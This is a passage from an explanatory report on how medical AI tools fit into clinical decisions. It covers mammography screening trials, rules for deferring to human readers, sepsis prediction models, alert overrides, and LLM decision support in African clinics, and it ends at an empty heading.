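To limit AI reliably, a scheme has to name automated readings as a kind of evidence and state the highest category they can support without other findings. LI-RADS already sets such a maximum for supporting features. The rule would also have to cover software that detects the main features, or a developer could avoid the limit by having the program report "washout" instead of a probability. One solution is to require a radiologist to check the images and confirm each main feature the software marks.

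The limit on AI is best set at the category that leads to treatment without a tissue diagnosis. A stricter rule that never let AI move a lesion into a biopsy category would prevent some needless biopsies but delay the diagnosis of cancers that radiologists overlook. A needle biopsy does less harm than an unnecessary operation and can correct the software's mistake. Where biopsy is dangerous, a limit at a lower category may make sense.

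The scheme also needs a limit on downgrades. For example, AI might be allowed to move a lesion from category 4A to category 3 only if the repeat scan goes ahead and an audit confirms that the cancer rate among downgraded lesions is below 2%. The audit is possible only if the report records the category before and after the AI reading.

Finally, someone has to check what each AI score means in the patients who will receive it. The Johns Hopkins results suggest that women with surgical scars need a separate conversion from score to risk, or at least a warning beside the label. No rule about categories can replace that check, because even a limit of one category gives too much weight to a score that has almost no value in a given group.

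## How screening programmes combine AI readings with human readers

Breast screening programmes can set explicit rules for what an AI reading may do, and researchers have tested several of these rules on large numbers of women. Most reporting schemes lack such rules. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a panel usually discusses it and decides whether to recall the woman for more imaging. In the German study described below, radiologists recalled about 42 of every 1,000 women, recommended a biopsy for 10 and found cancer in 6.

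There are four main ways to add AI:

| Role of the AI | Can it cause a recall by itself? | Can it prevent one by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the radiologist | No | No |
| Chooses between one and two human readers | No | No, but it can remove a second reader who might have objected |
| Acts as one of two independent readers, with a panel for disagreements | No, but it can send a case to the panel | No, but it replaces a reader who might have objected |
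| Clears low-risk mammograms alone | No | Yes |

In all the live trials described here, a person examined the mammogram before any recall. The arrangements differ mainly in how many people, if any, examine a mammogram before the woman gets the all-clear.

### AI as a prompt

In the simplest arrangement, software marks suspicious areas while the radiologist reads. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled two older studies of this arrangement. Cancer detection was 31% higher with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 10% lower to 91% higher.

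*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software prompted radiologists in two ways. It tagged 57% of examinations "normal" in their worklist, and it provided a "safety net" for the 1.5% with the most suspicious scores. In the safety net, the radiologist first read the images without any marks. An alert appeared only if she called them normal, showing her the suspicious region and prompting her to reconsider.

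Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds in 1,077 cases. The panel recalled 541 of those women, and 204 of the women recalled (38%) had cancer, about twice the usual share.

| Per 1,000 women, adjusted | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Biopsies | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Biopsies that found no cancer | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The last row is calculated from the biopsy rates and the share of biopsies that found cancer. Radiologists using AI sent slightly more women for biopsy, but the increase came from women who had cancer.

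PRAIM did not assign women at random, however. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and some used it for those tagged "normal" and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with statistical weights. Before the correction, the AI group had more recalls than the control group (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and only slightly more cancers detected (6.4 against 6.0). Several checks support the correction, but the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on it.

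The "normal" tag may also have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with the tag, or 13 per 100,000. In the control group, where the software computed the tag but did not show it in the viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. Automation bias would produce such a gap, but with so few cancers it could also be due to chance, or to how radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI.

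### AI that chooses between one and two readers

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The AI, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked images that scored 8 or higher.

A radiologist made every recall decision, but Sossavi and colleagues note that the usual default was reversed for women in the top 1% of AI risk. Radiologists had to recall these women unless they saw an obvious false positive.

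*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. Recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the full trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

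Some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not prove that screening works better. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

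The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% just meets that test. The 12% reduction cited in news reports is the best estimate, but the data are also compatible with a small increase. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 cm or more advanced (38 against 48), although the researchers present these counts as descriptive only.

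The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence for letting one radiologist read most mammograms. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial used a single type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Gommers told reporters that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

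### AI as one of two independent readers

If AI replaces one of the two radiologists, someone has to settle the cases where the AI and the remaining radiologist disagree. ScreenTrustCAD, a 2023 Swedish study of 55,581 women, used a panel. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading, and that any examination above a fixed AI score went to the panel even if no radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus AI found 4.70 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 2.80% of women, compared with 4.50 and 2.93% for two radiologists.

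Sossavi and colleagues also describe a simulation without a panel, in which women were recalled if either the AI or the radiologist gave a positive reading. The recall rate rose from 13.4% to 25.5%, while detection stayed at 6.43 per 1,000. These are the highest recall rates possible under that rule, and the women were an unusual group, so another programme would probably see a smaller rise. But an AI needs to be much more specific if its reading alone can trigger a recall than if its flags go to a panel.

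The GEMINI study in Aberdeen measured how many AI-flagged cases a human panel filters out. The AI read the mammograms of 10,889 women who also had ordinary double reading (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). It flagged 1,345 women whom the radiologists had not recalled. A panel of two or three people reviewed these cases, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers.

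An AI flag that contradicted two radiologists led to a cancer diagnosis in only 0.8% of cases. Among the women recalled by the panel that reviewed these cases, the rate was 20%. The 0.8% is below the 2% threshold for biopsy in BI-RADS, although it would be higher if the panel wrongly dismissed some cancers, which only follow-up can show. The panel reviewed 63% of the cases in 30 seconds or less each, and its most common reason not to recall a woman was that the area looked the same on an earlier mammogram.

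De Vries and colleagues then simulated a combined arrangement. The AI would replace the second reader only when it agreed with the first that a mammogram was normal, and its other flags would go to the panel as before. This would find 10.4% more cancers than double reading with almost the same number of recalls. Radiologists would do 31% fewer readings if the panel had one member, but only 19% fewer if it had three, because panel reviews would offset more of the saving.

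Most earlier evidence on AI as an independent reader came from simulations with old mammograms. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a much larger live trial in the UK is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader.

### AI that clears low-risk mammograms alone

Under this rule, no radiologist looks at the mammograms with the lowest scores. Some laboratories similarly file normal cervical slides without human review. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the rule on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. The AI system, Transpara, classified about two-thirds of the examinations as low risk, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

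Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that an AI approach to mammography reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. For each extra cancer detected, the programme would recall seven more women, six of whom would not have cancer.

ScreenPoint Medical, the AI's manufacturer, explains in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that every examination also went through standard double reading, including those the AI cleared. This protected the women and let the researchers count the cancers that radiologists found in mammograms the AI had cleared. It can't reveal the cancers that both missed, or show how radiologists would behave if they knew that nobody else would look at the cleared mammograms.

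Older simulations gave mixed results. In one from Malmö, having the AI clear about half of the examinations reduced recalls from 3.60% to 2.81% but also reduced detection from 8.60 to 8.19 cancers per 1,000. Other simulations also let the AI recall the highest-scoring women automatically, which would give it more power than it had in any of the live trials above. In a Danish simulation with 114,421 examinations, this kind of system found 6.81 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6.91 and recalled 2.06% of women instead of 2.53%.

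An AI score can also lead to another test after radiologists have cleared a mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, in which AI identified women with clear mammograms but a high risk of breast cancer. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. MRI also produces false alarms, about 80 per 1,000 screens in women with extremely dense breasts according to Wang and colleagues, so the benefit depends on choosing the right women to scan.

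### Deferral with two cut-offs

Software that clears some cases and leaves others to people needs a rule for deferral. The usual rule has two cut-offs on the AI's score:

1. If the score is below the lower cut-off, the software labels the mammogram normal.
2. If the score is above the upper cut-off, the software labels it suspicious.
3. If the score is between them, the software gives no answer and a person decides.

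Developers set the cut-offs on validation data, which are past mammograms from women whose outcomes they know. They might set the lower cut-off as high as they can while keeping 97% of the cancers above it, and the upper cut-off as low as they can while keeping 98% of the healthy women below it. They can also start from the workload, as in the Malmö simulation, where the researchers chose the lower cut-off to exclude about half of all examinations. Testing the software on the same data used to tune the cut-offs, as in one Turkish study that Sossavi and colleagues include, makes it look better than it is.

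A German group tested the two-cut-off rule on past mammograms in 2022, and PRAIM later used a version of it. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that the AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. Combining them raised sensitivity to 89.8% and specificity to 94.4%. The combination can outperform both because it uses the AI's reading only where the AI is confident, and the AI makes most of its mistakes elsewhere.

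PRAIM used separate models for its two cut-offs, one tuned for high sensitivity and the other for high specificity. Its labels were advice, so radiologists still read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and readings would have fallen by 56.7%.

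### Moving the lower cut-off

Raising the lower cut-off saves radiologists time but increases the number of missed cancers. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women with two readers each, and the AI clears mammograms that score below it. The middle row of this table is close to PRAIM's results, in which radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations tagged "normal". The other two rows are illustrative.

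| Share of mammograms cleared | Readings saved | Cancers missed that radiologists would find | Extra readings saved per extra cancer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80,000 | 4 | 20,000 |
| 57% | 114,000 | 10 | 5,700 |
| 70% | 140,000 | 30 | 1,300 |

Moving the cut-off from 57% to 70% saves another 26,000 readings but misses another 20 cancers, which is 1,300 readings saved per additional cancer missed. The average for the 70% cut-off is much higher, at about 4,700 readings per missed cancer (140,000 readings for 30 cancers), so it doesn't show this drop. A programme deciding whether to clear more mammograms should therefore use the last column.

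Radiologists in PRAIM took an average of 39 seconds to read an examination tagged "normal". At that speed, the last step saves about 14 hours of reading for each additional cancer missed, compared with about 60 hours for the step before it. Whether saving 14 hours is worth it depends on how the radiologists would use the time. As with the cervical slides, they could probably find more cancers by spending it on the other cases, since ordinary double reading finds about one cancer per 320 readings. If the programme employs fewer radiologists instead, no extra detections would offset the missed cancers.

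### Learned deferral and conformal prediction

A middle score shows that the AI is uncertain, but not that a radiologist would do better. In 2023 Google researchers described CoDoC, a system that learns when to defer to clinicians from the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis in each past case. It estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more often right for each range of scores, and defers to the clinicians in the ranges where they do better, which need not be in the middle.

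Researchers reported that, on past British screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading and missed no more cancers. CoDoC needs no access to the AI's internal workings, but it relies on clinicians performing as they did in the recorded cases. If they become less careful after AI takes over most of their work, it will defer to them too often.

Radiologists can also defer to the AI. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* used past mammograms to test an arrangement in which the AI made the final decision when the radiologist was uncertain. This rule gives the AI the most influence in cases that a panel would otherwise discuss, and it could let the AI determine whether someone is recalled.

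Conformal prediction sets the uncertain zone to hold an error rate that the programme chooses in advance. Suppose the programme wants the AI to clear at most 2% of the women who have cancer, and it has past mammograms from 999 women with cancer. It ranks their scores from lowest to highest and puts the lower cut-off at the 20th lowest. A new woman with cancer is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 possible positions in this ranking, and 20 of them are below the cut-off. Her chance of a wrong all-clear is therefore 20 in 1,000, or 2%. In general, for n past cancers and a chosen error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position

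k = α × (n + 1), rounded down

The programme sets the upper cut-off in the same way from the scores of healthy women, for example so that at most 1% of them score above it. A person reads any case that neither rule can classify. The method works with any AI, however poorly calibrated, but a bad AI will leave most women unclassified. The method also needs enough cancers to set the lower cut-off. For an error rate of 1%, k is zero with fewer than 99 cancers, so the AI may not clear anyone. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, finding 99 takes about 16,500 screenings.

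The guarantee is an average over all women with cancer. An AI could miss 2% of cancers overall while missing 11% in a group that has a tenth of the cancers and 1% among the other women. A programme can calibrate separately for such a group if it has enough past cancers from that group. The guarantee also holds only if new patients resemble past ones.

### Are the extra cancers overdiagnosed?

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Unlike in a false positive, the biopsy confirms the cancer, so neither a panel nor a pathologist can catch the mistake. The woman may then have surgery she did not need. Wang and colleagues cite estimates from about 10% to more than 50% of cancers, depending on the study's method.

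PRAIM gives some reason for concern. About 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that has not spread out of the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of DCIS rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancers rose by 8%, which could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, radiologists using AI found more of the lowest grade and fewer of the highest.

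The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel argues that MASAI points to a real benefit, because most of its extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But a small invasive cancer can also be overdiagnosed. The 11 extra cancers in GEMINI are somewhat more reassuring, because seven were invasive and grade 2 or 3, and the other four were intermediate- or high-grade DCIS.

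MASAI's higher sensitivity, 80.5% against 73.8%, doesn't settle the question either. Sensitivity here is the percentage of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. If AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other 1.2 may be cancers that the next screening would have found, in which case women are treated earlier, or cancers that would never have caused harm. If they are mainly the first kind, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

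### Cancers with low scores

Deferral does not help when the AI is confident but wrong. A cancer with a very low score falls in the cleared zone, so the software never passes it to a person. Widening the uncertain zone catches some of these cancers but requires more and more human readings.

Newer software may not make AI better at finding the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening, the share stayed at about 45%.

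Some of those misses are unavoidable. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* that, for 82 of 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme, radiologists found nothing abnormal on the earlier mammogram even when they looked again. A second reader would probably not have helped those women, but might have helped the other 37.

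### When the scanner or the population changes

Like a calibrated probability, a cut-off may not carry over to a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service, where it was more sensitive than the first reader (54.1% against 43.7%). When the researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, the scores had shifted enough to require new cut-offs. They found this while the AI had no effect on anyone's care, which is a good argument for such a trial run before a programme gives software any authority.

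Programmes may not be able to recalibrate the AI in time. The AI in GEMINI flagged 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, possibly because the software on the mammography machine had changed. The manufacturer had recommended recalibrating the AI first, but de Vries and colleagues could not do so because of time and governance constraints. They also paused further changes to the machines during the study, which a routine service could not do for long. The panel in Aberdeen handled the extra flags. A similar shift at the lower cut-off would be more dangerous, because no panel reviews the mammograms that the AI clears.

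A programme can check within days what shares of mammograms the AI flags and clears, and can move the cut-offs until those shares return to normal. This restores the workload, but if a new scanner makes cancers look more like normal tissue, the cleared mammograms may still include more cancers than before. Radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared mammograms, as with filed cervical slides, but at PRAIM's rate of about one detectable cancer in 5,800, a sample of 58,000 would be expected to contain only ten.

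## How decision-support software turns results into recommended treatments

Decision-support software combines entries in a patient's electronic record, such as a mammogram category, blood count or gene result, and suggests what a clinician should do next. Much of this software applies simple rules, but it can still give a result more weight by how it presents a suggestion or by counting the same evidence twice.

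### From a stored result to an alert

Painkiller alerts are a simple example. The gene CYP2C9 affects how fast the body clears several nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), and people who clear them slowly have a higher risk of side effects. A laboratory tests the gene and stores the result as a coded field, such as "poor metabolizer". When a doctor orders one of these drugs, a rule in the software checks for the code and opens an alert if it finds it. The doctor changes the order or overrides the alert. If a hospital uses a statistical model instead of a rule, the model combines many fields into a score, and the alert opens when the score crosses a threshold.

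*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts for these painkillers from 2020 to 2024. Clinicians accepted 63% of them overall, but 96% in emergency care and 43% in rheumatology. The gap was even larger by patient history, with 96% accepted for patients with no earlier NSAID and 40% for those who had already had one. Many of those overrides may have been sensible, because the gene result doesn't show whether a patient has already taken the drug without trouble.

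A correct code can also mean something different from what the rule was written to detect. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. The alert fired on diagnoses such as depression in the problem list, the record's running list of a patient's conditions, rather than on the reason for the current admission.

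### Alerts, lists and pre-filled orders

Suppose a program estimates that a patient has a 15% chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital can present that estimate in several ways:

| Form of output | What has to happen before treatment follows |
|---|---|
| A number in the record | A clinician finds it, interprets it and writes an order |
| A place on a ranked list | A clinician reaches the patient's name and writes an order |
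| An alert that interrupts | A clinician responds to it instead of dismissing it |
| A single recommendation with a pre-filled order | A clinician signs the order |
| An item ticked by default in a set of orders | A clinician signs the set, perhaps without noticing the item |

The evidence is identical in every row, but the clinician has less and less to do.

Alerts are much less effective when there are too many. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. At one academic hospital, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding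 can become a habit, and clinicians then miss alerts that could prevent harm. But a high override rate doesn't prove that care is unsafe. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may be a response to a duplicate message or a known exception.

In the painkiller study, clinicians overrode 43% of alerts when the drug came from an order set, a prepared group of orders for a common situation, and 37% when it did not. This hints that ready-made orders influence clinicians, perhaps by making them more attached to the drug, but they may also have used order sets for different kinds of patients. Defaults are also harder to audit than alerts. An override is recorded, but a clinician who overlooked a pre-ticked item leaves the same signature as one who agreed with it.

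### How a reading loses its origin

Provenance is information about where a finding came from. If a radiologist accepts a mark made by software and signs the report, the finding usually enters the record as her own. A later program then cannot distinguish it from something she saw unaided.

Take an invented patient with a mass on one ovary. Her age, symptoms and blood tests put the probability of cancer at 1.5%. Her path goes through two linked systems:

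1. At the local hospital, software reads the ultrasound and outlines a small solid area inside the mass. This finding has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the probability rises to about 6%.
2. The radiologist had taken the area for a blood clot. She changes her mind when she sees the outline, and signs a report with the coded entry "solid area: present".
3. A cancer centre imports the report and the images. Its risk model multiplies the odds by 4 because of the coded entry.
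4. The centre's own image-reading program marks the same area, and the risk model multiplies the odds by 4 again. The screen shows a probability of about 20%.
5. The centre uses a 10% threshold for advanced surgery, so the software recommends it and pre-fills the order.

The surgeon sees a radiologist's finding and a second AI program's reading that seem to confirm each other, although both come from the same patch of one scan. If the second program's reading adds nothing to the first's, the correct probability is still about 6%, which favours conservative surgery. The second reading would justify the advanced operation only if its likelihood ratio were above about 1.8 among patients whose scans the first program had already marked. Nobody can check whether it meets that threshold unless the record states that software prompted the radiologist's finding.

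Sepsis software has had a related problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first version of a widely used model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics could therefore raise the patient's score. The alert would then partly reflect that doctor's suspicion, but a colleague could easily mistake it for independent evidence.

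### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose record software many US hospitals use, released the first version of that model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.63, not far above chance. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. That threshold was within Epic's recommended range, according to the Healthcare IT News article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The study's counts give an alert a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, slightly less than what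 counts as one point of evidence in genetic variant classification. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged stays, or about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic had reported much better performance. One of the Michigan researchers said in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise, but that it was not wrong. Results also varied a lot between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

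In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on data from their own patients. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs given and procedures. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. For each system they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from their sensitivities and specificities.

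| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alert | 3.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but an alert was about four times as useful at MetroHealth as at Michigan. With these thresholds, a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not in the other two systems. A hospital that received such a score with a transferred patient would need to know where it came from to interpret it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also warn that the score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

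The model's false alarms still burden staff, who have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each real case when the alerts are meant to identify sepsis within the next 12 hours. The figures exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable at that stage. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

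Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts, so its alerts could not affect anyone's care. Its AUROC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. It did not fall when they used the first blood culture or antibiotic order as the cutoff instead. Part of the model's apparent accuracy may therefore come from patients whose doctors are already worried, although another accuracy measure that gives more weight to false alarms improved in the lactate analysis.

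In live use, alerts can also affect the standard used to judge their accuracy. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model came into use, which suggests this effect was small.

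### Effects on antibiotics and deaths

Accurate alerts help patients only if clinicians do something useful in response. Of the 11 studies of sepsis software in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured real-world outcomes.

One of the largest randomised trials tested a simple rule instead of a learned model. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes introducing alerts in random order on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The trial included about 60,000 patients, according to NEJM Clinician. The alert fired when a patient met at least two of three bedside criteria. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days fell and that clinicians ordered more lactate tests and intravenous fluids.

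The evidence that learned models save lives is weaker. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* covers 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments in San Diego, where a model called COMPOSER sent alerts to nurses. After its introduction, the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. But this was a before-and-after comparison with only 145 days in the "after" period, so other changes at the hospitals could explain some of the difference.

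Randomised trials have measured more directly how the software affects the time to antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which the median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The hospital also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the benefit may have come largely from the pharmacist's involvement. In a Thai trial, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

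Giving antibiotics faster does not always improve treatment. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports on a trial in which paging alerts increased recommended care for suspected sepsis. Doctors often stopped the antibiotics early, and cultures were often negative, so some patients probably did not need the drugs. A trial that measures only how quickly patients receive antibiotics would count treating those patients as a success.

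### Language models in working clinics

Large language models can comment on a clinician's whole plan, including the diagnosis, tests and drugs. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, first offered such advice only when clinicians asked. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda then redesigned the tool, AI Consult, to run in the background at set points in each visit. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool over nearly 40,000 visits. Physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* notes that OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study.

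A randomised trial of AI Consult followed in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers (health workers with a three-year diploma) to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The tool marked its concerns green, yellow or red. Clinicians did not have to follow the advice and remained responsible for every decision, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

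Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). But the two groups of clinicians did not clearly differ in their use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how they treated high blood pressure.

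One possible explanation is that AI improves the notes more than the care. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a plan for each and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined each patient independently and made all the treatment decisions. For 491 of the visits, the physician later rated both versions of the plan without being told which had used AI.

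The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. The physicians found an error in about 64% of the original plans. The revisions lowered that share by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance. Missing medications became slightly less common, but unhelpful tests became more common. Laboratory tests showed no clear gain in the detection of malaria, urinary infection or anaemia.

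In a selected group of 59 patients, academic doctors who read only the records found that the share of plans with errors fell by 16 percentage points after AI feedback. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The academic doctors had more training and may have been better at judging long-term risks, but the gap is a good reason for caution about trials that evaluate AI by reviewing records.

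In both countries a person made the final decision, but these people did not reliably separate good advice from bad. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the model's suggestions, and they were only slightly more likely than chance to pick those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. In Kenya, experts examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the alerts and partly followed 573. The experts considered the clinicians' decision whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the most common mistake was probably ignoring some of it.

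Hospitals also use language models to check whether care met a standard. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a randomised trial of near-real-time feedback on sepsis treatment. Clinical Trials Arena reports 82.9% compliance with a US sepsis standard in the AI group and 70.1% in the control group, with no significant effect on intensive care admissions or deaths within 30 days. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on deaths.

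### Design choices that limit influence

The error in the ovarian case would be easy to prevent if each finding were recorded with its source. The record could name the program and version that suggested the solid area, and state whether the radiologist had seen it before the software marked it. The cancer centre's model could then use the area only once. Software can also show how uncertain an input is. For example, the Michigan display could state next to a score of 14 that about 13% of patients who reached this score had sepsis. US criteria for decision-support software also include whether clinicians can inspect the basis of a recommendation. But none of the trials above compared a tool with and without this information, so they cannot show how much it changes decisions.

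Listing several options would put less pressure on the surgeon than one pre-filled order. The cancer centre's software could list conservative surgery, advanced surgery and a second expert ultrasound, with nothing selected. This would make it easier to choose an alternative to the advanced operation, although a surgeon who believed the wrong 20% figure might still choose it. The trials above did not test this choice either.

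*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies found it feasible to require clinicians to justify overriding serious alerts. However, this requirement makes it easier to agree with the software than to disagree. In a study in Nigeria, health workers who reported an error by the language model had to document it. They reported errors in only 0.5% of visits, yet 56% of the workers said at the end of the study that the model's feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the extra paperwork may explain the low number of reports.

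For invasive treatment, it would make more sense to ask clinicians for a reason when they accept the recommendation. The order form for an operation could require the surgeon to name a supporting finding that did not come from the software. A hospital could test this by adding the question to a random half of its surgical orders and comparing how often pathologists find benign tissue in each group. The hospital would also have to count delayed cancer diagnoses, because the question could discourage some operations that patients need.

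## How well human reviewers catch wrong AI outputs

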